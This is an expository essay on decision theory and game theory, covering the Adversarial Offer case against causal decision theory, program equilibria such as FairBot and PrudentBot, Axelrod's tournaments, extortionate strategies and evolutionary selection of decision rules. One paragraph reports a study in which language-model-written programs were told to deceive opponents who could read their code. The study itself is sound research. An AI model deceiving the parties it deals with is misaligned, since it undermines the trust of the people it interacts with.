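*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case called Adversarial Offer, in which an agent who follows causal decision theory pays to play a game it could have declined at no loss. Causal theorists can't defend this agent as they can defend the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem, by saying that it made the best choice from poor options.

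A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all of this.

The box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly, which has a 25% chance of happening. Buying is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average, so EDT and LDT agents don't buy.

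A CDT agent treats the contents of the boxes as settled. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities it gives to the seller having predicted box 1 and box 2, and $p_0$ the probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 is full unless she predicted box 1, so it is full with probability $p_0+p_2$, and box 2 is full with probability $p_0+p_1$. Together these come to

$$(p_0+p_2)+(p_0+p_1) = 1+p_0 \geq 1.$$

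So the agent must think that at least one box has a 50% or higher chance of being full. By its own formula, buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and it buys. The seller makes 25 cents on average. Once the agent has paid, it agrees with her that the box is probably empty, because its own choice is now evidence of that.

A second version makes the loss certain. The seller predicts on Sunday and the sale is on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit itself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday. A CDT agent expects that it will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents, although it could have kept its money by refusing both offers. Philosophers call a series of deals that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. The fault lies in how the agent will choose on Tuesday, since an EDT agent that knew it would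 be using CDT by then would also pay on Monday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think the case is devastating for CDT in its usual form, and they consider several replies a causal theorist could make. One is that nobody could predict a careful buyer this well, but the seller only has to beat chance. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the box instead of $3. A CDT agent still values one of the boxes at least 12.5 cents above its price, and she makes $1 − 0.4 × $2.25 = $0.10 per sale on average. People are about this predictable at rock-paper-scissors, where one online program had won 61% more rounds than it lost after about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

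A buyer would do better by choosing at random in a way the seller can't predict. If the seller expects a purchase and fills one box, a buyer who tosses a coin to pick a box finds the $3 half the time and makes 50 cents on average. An EDT agent would prefer to toss the coin, but a CDT agent never strictly prefers to, since by its formula a random choice can't be worth more than the better box. If the seller can also see the buyer take out a coin, and empties the boxes when that happens, the CDT agent has a causal reason not to toss it and buys a box as before.

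Another reply is that CDT was never meant for such situations, so they are not a fair test of it. This is hard to reconcile with the importance causal theorists attach to Newcomb's problem, which has the same features.

A better reply for the causal theorist is that choices made on different days come from different standpoints and need not cohere. EDT's defenders can hardly object, because in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an EDT agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing before seeing into the boxes but would take both afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant the parallel but point out that the agent in the transparent case sees the money between the two choices, whereas nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday. The reply also doesn't apply to the original offer, which involves a single choice.

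The remaining option is to repair CDT. A CDT agent that chose its whole policy on Monday would refuse to pay the 20 cents, but it would still buy a box if the boxes were the only offer. Some causal theorists restrict the agent to *ratifiable* acts, which still look best once the agent knows it will do them. No act is ratifiable here. An agent that knows it will take box 1 would prefer box 2, and one that knows it will buy nothing should think that both boxes are probably full, so it would prefer to buy one. A third repair lets the agent hold several probability estimates and judge each purchase by the least favourable. That agent buys nothing, and it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because doing so is better on every estimate.

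This last repair seems to me the most damaging to any claim that the case refutes two-boxing as such.

The case refutes the combination of two-boxing with a single probability for each box, at least for agents that can't hide what they are about to do. EDT agents can still be exploited in other cases, since they alone lose money to evidential blackmail.

### Programs that read each other's code

The seller profits because she can predict the buyer but the buyer can't predict her. If the players can inspect each other, prediction can help them cooperate instead.

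In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before it moves. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative example in the prisoner's dilemma is a pair of two-player CliqueBots, which cooperate only with code identical to their own. They get 2 each, and a player who submits a different program gets at most 1. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a stray comment to one copy makes both defect.

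In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues wanted programs that respond to what an opponent does, not to how its code is written. Their "FairBot" searches for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as arithmetic proves only true things, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call this property *unexploitable*, a narrower use of the word than the everyday one because it rules out only that outcome.

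Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself.

1. Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first.
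2. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of $A$. So if $A$ is provable, $B$ is true. In the same way, if $B$ is provable, $A$ is true.
3. If "$A$ and $B$" is provable, then each half is provable, so by step 2 both halves are true.
4. Arithmetic can prove step 3. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove "$A$ and $B$", and both FairBots find their proofs and cooperate.

The two programs needn't share any code. They can be written in different programming languages, and even their proof systems can differ to some extent.

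FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns one point less than it would by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' "PrudentBot" avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. For the second proof, it may assume that arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, it couldn't prove that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PrudentBot and FairBot would not cooperate with each other. The table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

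| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Among these programs, only CliqueBot ever scores higher than PrudentBot against the same opponent, and only when that opponent is another CliqueBot. But this result depends on which opponents are included, as it did in the tournament. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with DefectBot. Against TrollBot, CooperateBot gets 2 and all the others in the table get 1. Barasz and colleagues show that one can design such an opponent against any program, as Skalse did against any decision theory. They add that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in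 nature, though they have no formal way to exclude it.

Real programs can't search for proofs for ever, and Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found that when proofs have a maximum length, the outcomes are often the opposite of what one would expect. They left ten problems open, including what happens when DupocBot, a FairBot with a limit on proof length, meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* and checked the proof by computer.

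Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof into another of equal length, so when the two programs play each other, their proof searches either both succeed or both fail, and they make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, therefore gets 0 whatever the limit on proof length.

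All this depends on seeing the opponent's whole program. Duclaux and colleagues also consider a DupocBot that can only assign probabilities to which program it faces, and that cooperates if a large enough share of the candidates would provably cooperate. It can lose to a defector that looks like a cooperator. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap in a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the opponent, the only possible equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

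Transparency can come in degrees. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with adjustable numbers and derives how strongly one player's behaviour must respond to the other's settings before selfish learning turns from defection towards cooperation. For example, with the payoffs used here, a player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 when the opponent cooperates, so a player benefits from cooperating more often if this raises the opponent's rate of cooperation by more than half as much.

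### Running the opponent instead of proving things about it

It may be impossible in practice to prove things about a large neural network, but one can still run it. However, two programs that run each other never finish. Oesterheld (2019) solves this with a FairBot that cooperates immediately with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without simulating further, and each program above it in the chain copies that move. With $\epsilon$ at 5%, the chain is 19 simulations long on average. The program also cooperates with DefectBot one time in twenty, which lowers its average payoff against DefectBot from 1 to 0.95.

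*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the method to more players. When each program simulates two opponents instead of one, new simulations start faster than old ones end. The paper's programs avoid this by reading a shared list of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations go. With such a list, these programs can sustain almost all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's can, namely any that give each player more than the others could hold them down to.

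Without a shared source of randomness, these programs can't always sustain equal cooperation. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate. A defector can take 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer. Suppose the first pirate's program defects at random three quarters of the time. The other two programs each detect this independently, at most three quarters of the time, so both hire a lawyer in at most nine cases out of sixteen. The first pirate averages more than 10 whatever the other two do, so equal cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs.

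*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used a language model, Kimi K2, to write the programs. The players wrote programs over ten rounds, and each could read the code its opponent had used in the previous round. Players instructed to deceive when it was to their advantage barely outscored their opponents in both a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game. This suggests that intending to exploit an opponent who can read one's code isn't enough to succeed, though ten runs with one model can't show that visible code protects against deception in general.

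What these results imply for the ranking of decision theories depends on whether the designer or the program is choosing. A designer who follows CDT can submit PrudentBot, because the opponent reads the code and so the choice of code causes the opponent's move. A program that itself follows CDT and takes the opponent's move as given defects, and gets 1 against PrudentBot and 1 against its own copies. PrudentBot behaves much as LDT's supporters hope an LDT agent would, and Barasz and colleagues say that alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work. But they specify each program's behavior directly rather than deriving it from a decision theory.

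Program equilibrium also does not determine who gets the larger share. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program could always cooperate and the other could cooperate only 60% of the time, and each would defect if the other departed from this plan. The first then averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. Both averages exceed the 1 that each would get from mutual defection, so by Tennenholtz's theorem some pair of programs makes this an equilibrium, and another pair does the same with the roles reversed.

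### Losing to a player who cannot respond

In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev described a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human and the other is a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly. In Soares and Fallenstein's telling, the human doesn't know in detail how UDT works but knows that the agent is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since anything higher would get it nothing.

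The human, who is the weaker player, gets $9 and the agent gets $1. The agent's predictions don't have to be perfect for the human to benefit from demanding $9. Suppose the agent demands $5 whenever it fails to foresee the human's demand. Demanding $9 then succeeds only when the agent foresees it, while demanding $5 always succeeds, so the human does better on average by demanding $9 if the agent is right more than five times in nine.

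*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, reduces the game to $3, and its commenters note that the result is close to Chicken. One points out that the human could get the same $9 by showing the number and leaving the room. Another says that a rock on the accelerator beats any intelligent driver at Chicken. A third objects that the rock isn't winning, because it doesn't mind crashing. This objection holds for the rock but not for the human, who wants the money and gets it by being unable to react to what the other player does.

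A CDT or EDT agent that foresaw the 9 would also write 1, so the problem isn't specific to UDT. The result is awkward for UDT because its followers are supposed to choose policies. A policy of demanding 5 whatever the human does would cost the agent $1 against someone who stubbornly demands 9, but a human who knew about the policy would ask for 5. An updateless agent refuses blackmail by the same reasoning. The reasoning fails here because the agent learns of the 9 by calculation, not observation. Under existing versions of UDT, agents don't update on what they observe, but they do take into account whatever they can calculate.

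The same gap produces a puzzle called "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can reason that the agent will simulate it, learn whether the opaque box contains $1 million, treat that as settled, and take both boxes to gain an extra $1,000. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. An agent too weak to run the simulation could have taken one box and received $1 million.

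One remedy would be to make the agent ignore some of its own calculations too, and settle on a policy before it works out what the others will do. But if that helps one player, it helps all of them. Each then wants to commit before it has understood the others, because whoever understands first becomes the one who adapts. This is a *commitment race*. If two players rush to commit to demanding 9, both get nothing. The race depends on which player's reasoning takes the other's result as given, and not necessarily on who decides first in time. Wei Dai, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, lists it among the problems that UDT has uncovered but not solved, and writes that it is unclear how to make the obvious remedy work.

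A commenter on Dai's post argues that no theory could escape this entirely. Any sensible theory tells a driver to swerve when a rock is coming straight at them. Suppose an ideal theory X also gives a unique answer in every game. Two X drivers are in the same position, so they would have to share the outcome evenly, for example by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. With the earlier Chicken payoffs (1 for going straight while the other swerves, −1 for swerving alone), each averages 0. The rock gets 1 against X, so it does better against X than another X driver does. Dai replies that a rock isn't a decision theory, and that the lone CDT agent among TDT agents is a harder puzzle because it can reason and has good grounds not to change.

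Dai's distinction affects what each example can show. Nobody has reason to adopt the rule followed by the rock or by the cardboard marked "defect". But the rock shows that success in a strategic test can't depend only on skill at responding, since the opponents who gain most from a skilled responder have no such skill.

### Would an agent keep its own theory?

A decision theory might pass every test against other players, and its own followers might still prefer to give it up. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a correct theory should endorse its own use, and they criticize CDT because it doesn't.

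Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a CDT agent that can rewrite its own code. The agent is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it changes nothing, both will defect and it will get a payoff of 1. If it rewrites itself now to cooperate with the copy, the copy will inherit the change, both will cooperate, and it will get 2. A CDT agent rewrites itself because doing so causes the copy to cooperate.

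Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself only after it has been copied. Changing its own code no longer affects the copy, so a CDT agent leaves its code unchanged and defects. Its preferences and the game are the same before and after the copying.

The theory that a CDT agent would adopt if it could pick any is nicknamed "son of CDT". An agent that follows it does whatever the original agent would have wanted to commit to at the moment of the switch. It takes account of predictions and copies made from it after the switch, because the switch causally affects them, but it ignores any resemblance that dates from earlier. If the agent switches on Wednesday, it will one-box for a predictor who scans it on Thursday and cooperate with a copy made that day. It will two-box for a predictor who scanned it on Tuesday and defect against a copy made then.

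Son of CDT is stable in that its followers don't want to change again, but it still has CDT's weakness against anyone who holds an old copy of the agent's code. Soares and Fallenstein show that this person could blackmail the agent, and that the agent might pay up to $49 million to avoid a modification that would have protected it.

Some causal theorists accept all of this. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce as holding that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time. Many moral philosophers similarly think that utilitarianism could be true even if people who tried to follow it would do more harm than good. For CDT, this position distinguishes a rational act from a useful disposition, and someone who relies on that distinction can no longer offer CDT as the answer to the designer's question.

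EDT isn't stable either, since its followers would pay to bind themselves before looking into the transparent boxes. LDT does best here because updateless agents don't need to bind themselves in this way, but it isn't fully stable. In "agent simulates predictor", the powerful agent would want to bind itself to one-boxing before running its simulation, and existing versions of LDT don't already commit it to one-boxing.

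Dai raises another difficulty about selfish agents. Before it is copied, a selfish agent wants both of its successors to prosper. Afterwards each successor cares only about itself, so neither wants what the original wanted. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that the agent's values don't refer to itself in this way, although human values apparently do.

### Where the criteria conflict

The table compares the three theories on each test. In the hidden-defector row, the agent plays an anonymous prisoner's dilemma in a population made up mostly of its own copies.

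| Test | CDT | EDT | LDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer | buys, loses $0.25 on average | declines | declines |
| Evidential blackmail | refuses | pays | refuses |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a copy | gets 1 | gets 2 | gets 2 |
| Match with a hidden defector | defects, gets 1 | cooperates, gets 0 | cooperates, gets 0 |
| Opponent certain to demand $9 of $10 | gets $1 | gets $1 | gets $1 in existing versions |
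| Would keep its own theory | no, prefers son of CDT | no | yes for what it observes, not always for what it calculates |

CDT's good and bad results both come from ignoring correlations that the agent's act doesn't cause. This protects the agent from the evidential blackmailer and the hidden defector, but it also lets the seller profit from the agent and means that it gets only 1 against its copy. So just making the agent pay more or less attention to correlations can't add the cooperation while keeping the protection.

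Reading the opponent's code removes part of the conflict. PrudentBot gets 2 from its copies and 1 from a defector, the best available result in each match. Reading code doesn't help against the player who demands $9, because the agent already knows exactly what that player will do, and this knowledge costs it the money.

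## Computer tournaments and evolving populations

No program in the previous section did best against every opponent, so comparing programs means adding up their results across a field of opponents. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made this method famous. In 1979 he invited 14 experts to submit programs for a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself, and against a program that moved at random. In each round, both programs got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 point if they defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and the other got 0. The program with the most points overall won.

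### Tit-for-tat's two victories

Tit-for-tat won the first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, while two players who always cooperate get 600 each. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again. He attributed its success to four properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates again, and opponents can easily see what it is doing.

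Tit-for-tat can't win a match, though, because it defects only after its opponent has. With these payoffs, it finishes level or 5 points behind. It lost 230 to 225 to Joss, which plays like tit-for-tat but occasionally adds a defection. Two tit-for-tats would have scored 600 each in the same match.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, rescored the first tournament in several ways. (Amnon Rapoport, the first author, is not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) They point out that most sports rank competitors by matches won, and that football champions are not chosen by total goals. The table combines their results with new calculations from the match scores they print.

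| How to pick the winner | Winner | Tit-for-tat's result |
|---|---|---|
| Total points | Tit-for-tat | first, 504 a match |
| Matches won | Joss, with 12 of 14 | last, with none |
| Groups of five, then a final between the three group winners | Tideman and Chieruzzi's program, in 30.0% of possible draws | wins 11.0% of draws |
| Total points among the top eight only | the program that had come sixth | 4 points behind, out of about 4,790 |

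Joss won 12 matches but came only 12th on points. (Rapoport and colleagues credit the 12 wins to a different program, but that program has only 10 wins in their own match scores.) Over the whole field, the rank correlation between points and matches won was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

For the third row, Rapoport and colleagues worked through all 756,756 ways of dividing the 15 programs into groups. Tit-for-tat reached the final in 42.1% of these divisions, more often than any other program, but usually lost there. Its opponents in the final were nearly always other programs that start by cooperating. Such programs score about 600 points each against one another, so a few points could decide a final. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, which is weak evidence that it is the better strategy, because it would get exactly that result by cooperating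 for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two.

Tit-for-tat's own victory was fragile too, because it depended on a single opponent. Tit-for-tat beat Tideman and Chieruzzi's program by 61 points in total. Against a program by Jim Graaskamp, tit-for-tat scored 597 points and Tideman and Chieruzzi's scored 310. Without Graaskamp's entry, tit-for-tat would have lost by 226 points. Axelrod knew this and called such programs "kingmakers".

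Rapoport and colleagues also question the payoffs. They cite an experiment with seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation rates ranged from 26.8% to 77.4%, and simulations in which different payoffs produced different winners. They suspect, but did not run a tournament to test, that tit-for-tat would not win if a lone defector gained 200 and the other player lost 200, while mutual cooperation gave each player only 1.

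The result of the second tournament has held up better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, because some of the programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original, won 31%, so with different random numbers Axelrod might have announced another winner. Knight and colleagues then added up to four strategies from a library of 209 later ones, in every possible combination. Tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time, depending on how many they added.

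Tit-for-tat did much worse in a larger field of 272 strategies, where the best of the original entries was Borufsen's program, in 16th place. Knight and colleagues conclude that the 1980 field was especially favourable to tit-for-tat. The entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that would cooperate with it, so 75% of all moves were cooperative. Tit-for-tat also did worse when each move had a 1% chance of being reversed. Borufsen's program then ranked tenth among the original entries, and tit-for-tat finished below it.

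### Beating opponents and losing the tournament

Joss was an early sign that a program can win most of its matches and still do badly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that take this to an extreme. An *extortionate* strategy guarantees its user a fixed multiple of whatever the opponent earns above the 1 point a round from mutual defection. If $s_X$ is the extortioner's average score per round and $s_Y$ the opponent's, then in a long match

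$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1),$$

whatever the opponent does. The extortioner chooses the factor $\chi$, and it needs to remember only the previous round. For $\chi = 3$, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the opponent alone defected, 7/26 after it alone defected, and never after mutual defection.

Whenever the opponent raises its own score, it raises the extortioner's by three times as much. The opponent scores highest by always cooperating, which gives it an average of 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73. Press and Dyson add that an opponent who understands this might refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, though that is futile if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch".

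Tit-for-tat belongs to the same mathematical family, with $\chi = 1$, so it forces equal scores. When it meets an extortioner, both equations must hold, which is possible only if each player gets 1. Two extortioners also get 1 each. The table gives the average score per round for the strategy in each row.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against an extortioner | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
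| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Extortioner** ($\chi = 3$) | 1 | 1 | 3.73 |

In a long match, tit-for-tat never averages more than its opponent, while the extortioner always does at least as well as its opponent. But tit-for-tat can still have the higher average across a whole field. Suppose a share $t$ of the field plays tit-for-tat, a share $c$ cooperates unconditionally, and the rest are extortioners. Tit-for-tat's average then exceeds the extortioner's by $2t - 0.73c$, so the extortioner comes out ahead only if the cooperators outnumber the tit-for-tats by more than 2.75 to 1.

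Stewart and Plotkin (2012) responded to this discovery in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* by rerunning Axelrod's tournament with strategies from the new family added. According to *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* (2023), extortionate strategies and constant defection won the most head-to-head matches, but a cooperative strategy from that family got the highest total score, ahead of tit-for-tat.

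A larger tournament shows the same split. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used search algorithms to train strategies for the highest total payoff. Each strategy started as a general template, such as a table that gives a move for each combination of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. The algorithms adjusted the template over many generations. The researchers then ran a tournament of 176 strategies 50,000 times.

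Trained strategies took the top 11 places on points. The leader averaged 2.96 points a round but outscored only about 48 of its 175 opponents. The program that always defects outscored about 162 opponents, and an extortionate strategy with a factor of 4 outscored about 151. Neither was in the top 15 on points, and no strategy was in the top 15 on both points and matches won. The top scorers cooperated with each other and took advantage of weaker programs.

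The trained strategies had an advantage because Harper and colleagues had trained them against much the same opponents they later faced. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, tested how well such results hold in other tournaments by running 45,686 of them, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. When matches had a fixed length, trained strategies filled most of the top places. When matches could end at random after any round, the strategy that always defects had the second-best typical rank. Many of these matches ended almost at once, because Glynatsi and Knight drew the chance of ending from the whole range between 0 and 1. The published version, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper 2024), concludes that no strategy yet does well in every type of tournament.

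Points can also mislead. Glynatsi and Knight recount that in a 2004 tournament, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that recognised one another and colluded to raise one member's score. Three of them took the top three places. Rapoport and colleagues found a negative correlation (−0.45) between points and matches won in that tournament. The collusion may have contributed to this, since the helper programs would have won many matches but scored few points if they defected against outsiders.

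Every entry in these contests is a strategy for one game, and followers of different decision theories could submit the same one, so the results don't rank the theories. A CDT agent has a causal reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat, since defecting now brings retaliation in the next round. If it knew it would play tit-for-tat for exactly 200 rounds, it would cooperate until the last round, then defect, and score 602 points. An LDT agent would do the same, because the two theories disagree about cases with predictors or copies, and tit-for-tat neither predicts the agent nor reasons as it does.

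Another problem is that a strategy may suit only one game, and using more games helps with this. Airiau, Saha and Sen (2007), in *Evolutionary Tournament-Based Comparison of Learning and Non-Learning Algorithms for Iterated Games*, had nine algorithms play 57 games, one for each distinct way in which two players with two actions each can have conflicting preferences. The winning algorithm responds to how often the opponent has made each move. A generalised tit-for-tat beat only the random player.

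### When earnings determine numbers

Airiau and colleagues also let agents switch to whichever algorithms had earned the most, so that the field changed from one generation to the next. The simplest model of such a process is the replicator equation,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

where $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, $f_i$ is the average payoff of its users, and $\bar f$ is the average payoff of everyone. A strategy spreads if its users earn more than average and shrinks if they earn less. How well the population as a whole is doing makes no difference. If everybody's payoff fell by 1, the shares would change exactly as before. (Some methods of training language models likewise score each answer relative to others.)

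Selection can therefore lower everyone's payoff. If a large population plays the anonymous game from the 99-to-1 tournament, CDT agents earn more than LDT agents as long as the LDT agents cooperate. As the CDT agents multiply, the average payoff falls. Once the LDT agents are down to half the population, they stop cooperating, and everyone gets 1.

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, when nearly everyone uses it, a small group of newcomers using any other strategy does worse. Let $E(s,t)$ be the payoff of strategy $s$ against strategy $t$. Then $s$ is stable if, for every other strategy $t$, either

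$$E(s,s) > E(t,s),$$

or the two are equal and $E(s,t) > E(t,t)$. The first condition matters most because rare newcomers nearly always meet the incumbents. The second covers newcomers who do just as well as the incumbents against them, and asks who does better against the newcomers.

Extortion fails this test because in a population of extortioners everybody gets 1, and a tit-for-tat newcomer also gets 1 from them but gets 3 whenever it meets another tit-for-tat. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that extortionate strategies do poorly in large evolving populations, and that generous strategies, which cooperate and forgive defections, replace them. A supercomputer search described in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* found a few strategies with a three-round memory that cooperate with their own copies and still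 never let an opponent outscore them in the long run. They also resist replacement in populations of any size.

### Selecting rules for handling uncertainty

Evolutionary models usually select among strategies for a single game. *The ecological rationality of decision criteria* (Galeazzi and Galeazzi, 2020) instead selects among general decision rules and tests each rule on many games. It begins with an example of two rules and two games.

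One type of agent assumes the other player is equally likely to take each action and maximises expected utility. The other type uses *maximin*, which selects the action with the best worst case. They play a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. Each cell gives the row player's payoff.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: other plays I | Other plays II | Coordination game: other plays I | Other plays II |
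|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Play I** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Play II** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected-utility maximiser and the maximin agent both choose action I, defection, because it has a higher expected utility than action II (2 versus 1) and a better worst case (1 versus 0). They choose differently in the coordination game. The expected-utility maximiser plays action II, which has the higher expected utility (1.5 versus 1), while the maximin agent plays action I, which has the better worst case (1 versus 0).

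Which type earns more depends on the share $x$ of expected-utility maximisers in the population. Everyone gets 1 from the prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination game, a maximin agent gets 1 whoever it meets, while an expected-utility maximiser gets 3 from its own kind and 0 from a maximin agent. The average total from both games is therefore $1 + 3x$ for a maximiser and 2 for a maximin agent, so the maximisers spread only if they start with more than a third of the population.

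Both rules are therefore evolutionarily stable here. A population of maximisers gets 4 each and a population of maximin agents gets 2 each, but a lone maximiser among maximin agents gets only 1 and dies out. The universal adoption test would favour expected utility, but selection may never produce a population of maximisers. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* notes that a population converges on a strategy that is the only strict equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game, but that its path can be much more complicated when there are several equilibria.

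To avoid relying on two hand-picked games, Galeazzi and Galeazzi generated them at random. In each simulation run, four rules played 10,000 symmetric games with between 2 and 15 actions. For each game, the computer drew between two and seven probability distributions over the opponent's actions, and these served as every player's beliefs. Expected-utility maximisers averaged the distributions and then chose the best action. Maximin agents judged an action by the least favourable distribution. The other two rules minimised regret, which is the gap between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded. (One version measures the gap separately for each thing the opponent might do. The other compares expected utilities under each distribution.)

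With five or more actions and payoffs of up to 50, expected utility did better than all three rivals against every kind of opponent in 135 of 150 runs. A rule that does this spreads from almost any starting mix of rules. With only two actions, expected utility did so in none of 30 runs, while the first version of regret minimisation did so in 28. Maximin usually came last.

The margins were often tiny. In the example results that Galeazzi and Galeazzi print, expected-utility maximisers average 32.29 against each other, and regret minimisers average 32.27 against them. Under the replicator equation, even a lead this small ends in a takeover if it lasts, but many of the differences found with few beliefs or few actions were not statistically significant.

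Where regret minimisation did best, the reason seems to be that the players' beliefs were often wrong, because the computer drew them without regard to what opponents would do. Galeazzi and Galeazzi checked this with decisions that involve no opponent. When the true probabilities lay within the range of the agent's beliefs, expected utility was ahead in nearly every setting. When they lay outside it, the results resembled those from the games.

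The ranking might change if the agents could learn. It also provides little evidence about CDT, EDT and LDT, because under all four rules an agent's beliefs about its opponent's move stay the same whichever action it considers. The agents don't consider whether an opponent of their own type will choose as they do. In the example's prisoner's dilemma, all the agents defect against their own kind and get 1.

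### Selecting between FDT and CDT

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulates a contest between FDT and CDT. Topper also describes EDT but leaves it out of the simulations, citing its problems and unpopularity. The first game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect. The defectors represent CDT agents, which would also defect in this game.

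Before moving, each player gets a signal of the opponent's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and otherwise names one of the other two types at random. An FDT agent combines the signal with the known population shares to infer which type it probably faces. It then assumes that every FDT agent who gets the same signal will make the same choice. If the signal reads "FDT", cooperating is worth 6.16 in the first generation and defecting is worth 4.30, so the agent cooperates. If the signal names either of the other types, it defects.

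In each generation, agents meet in random pairs 100 times. The program then copies 1% of them, with high earners more likely to be copied, and removes 1%, with low earners more likely to be removed. It also reassigns 0.1% to a random type, a step Topper calls mutation.

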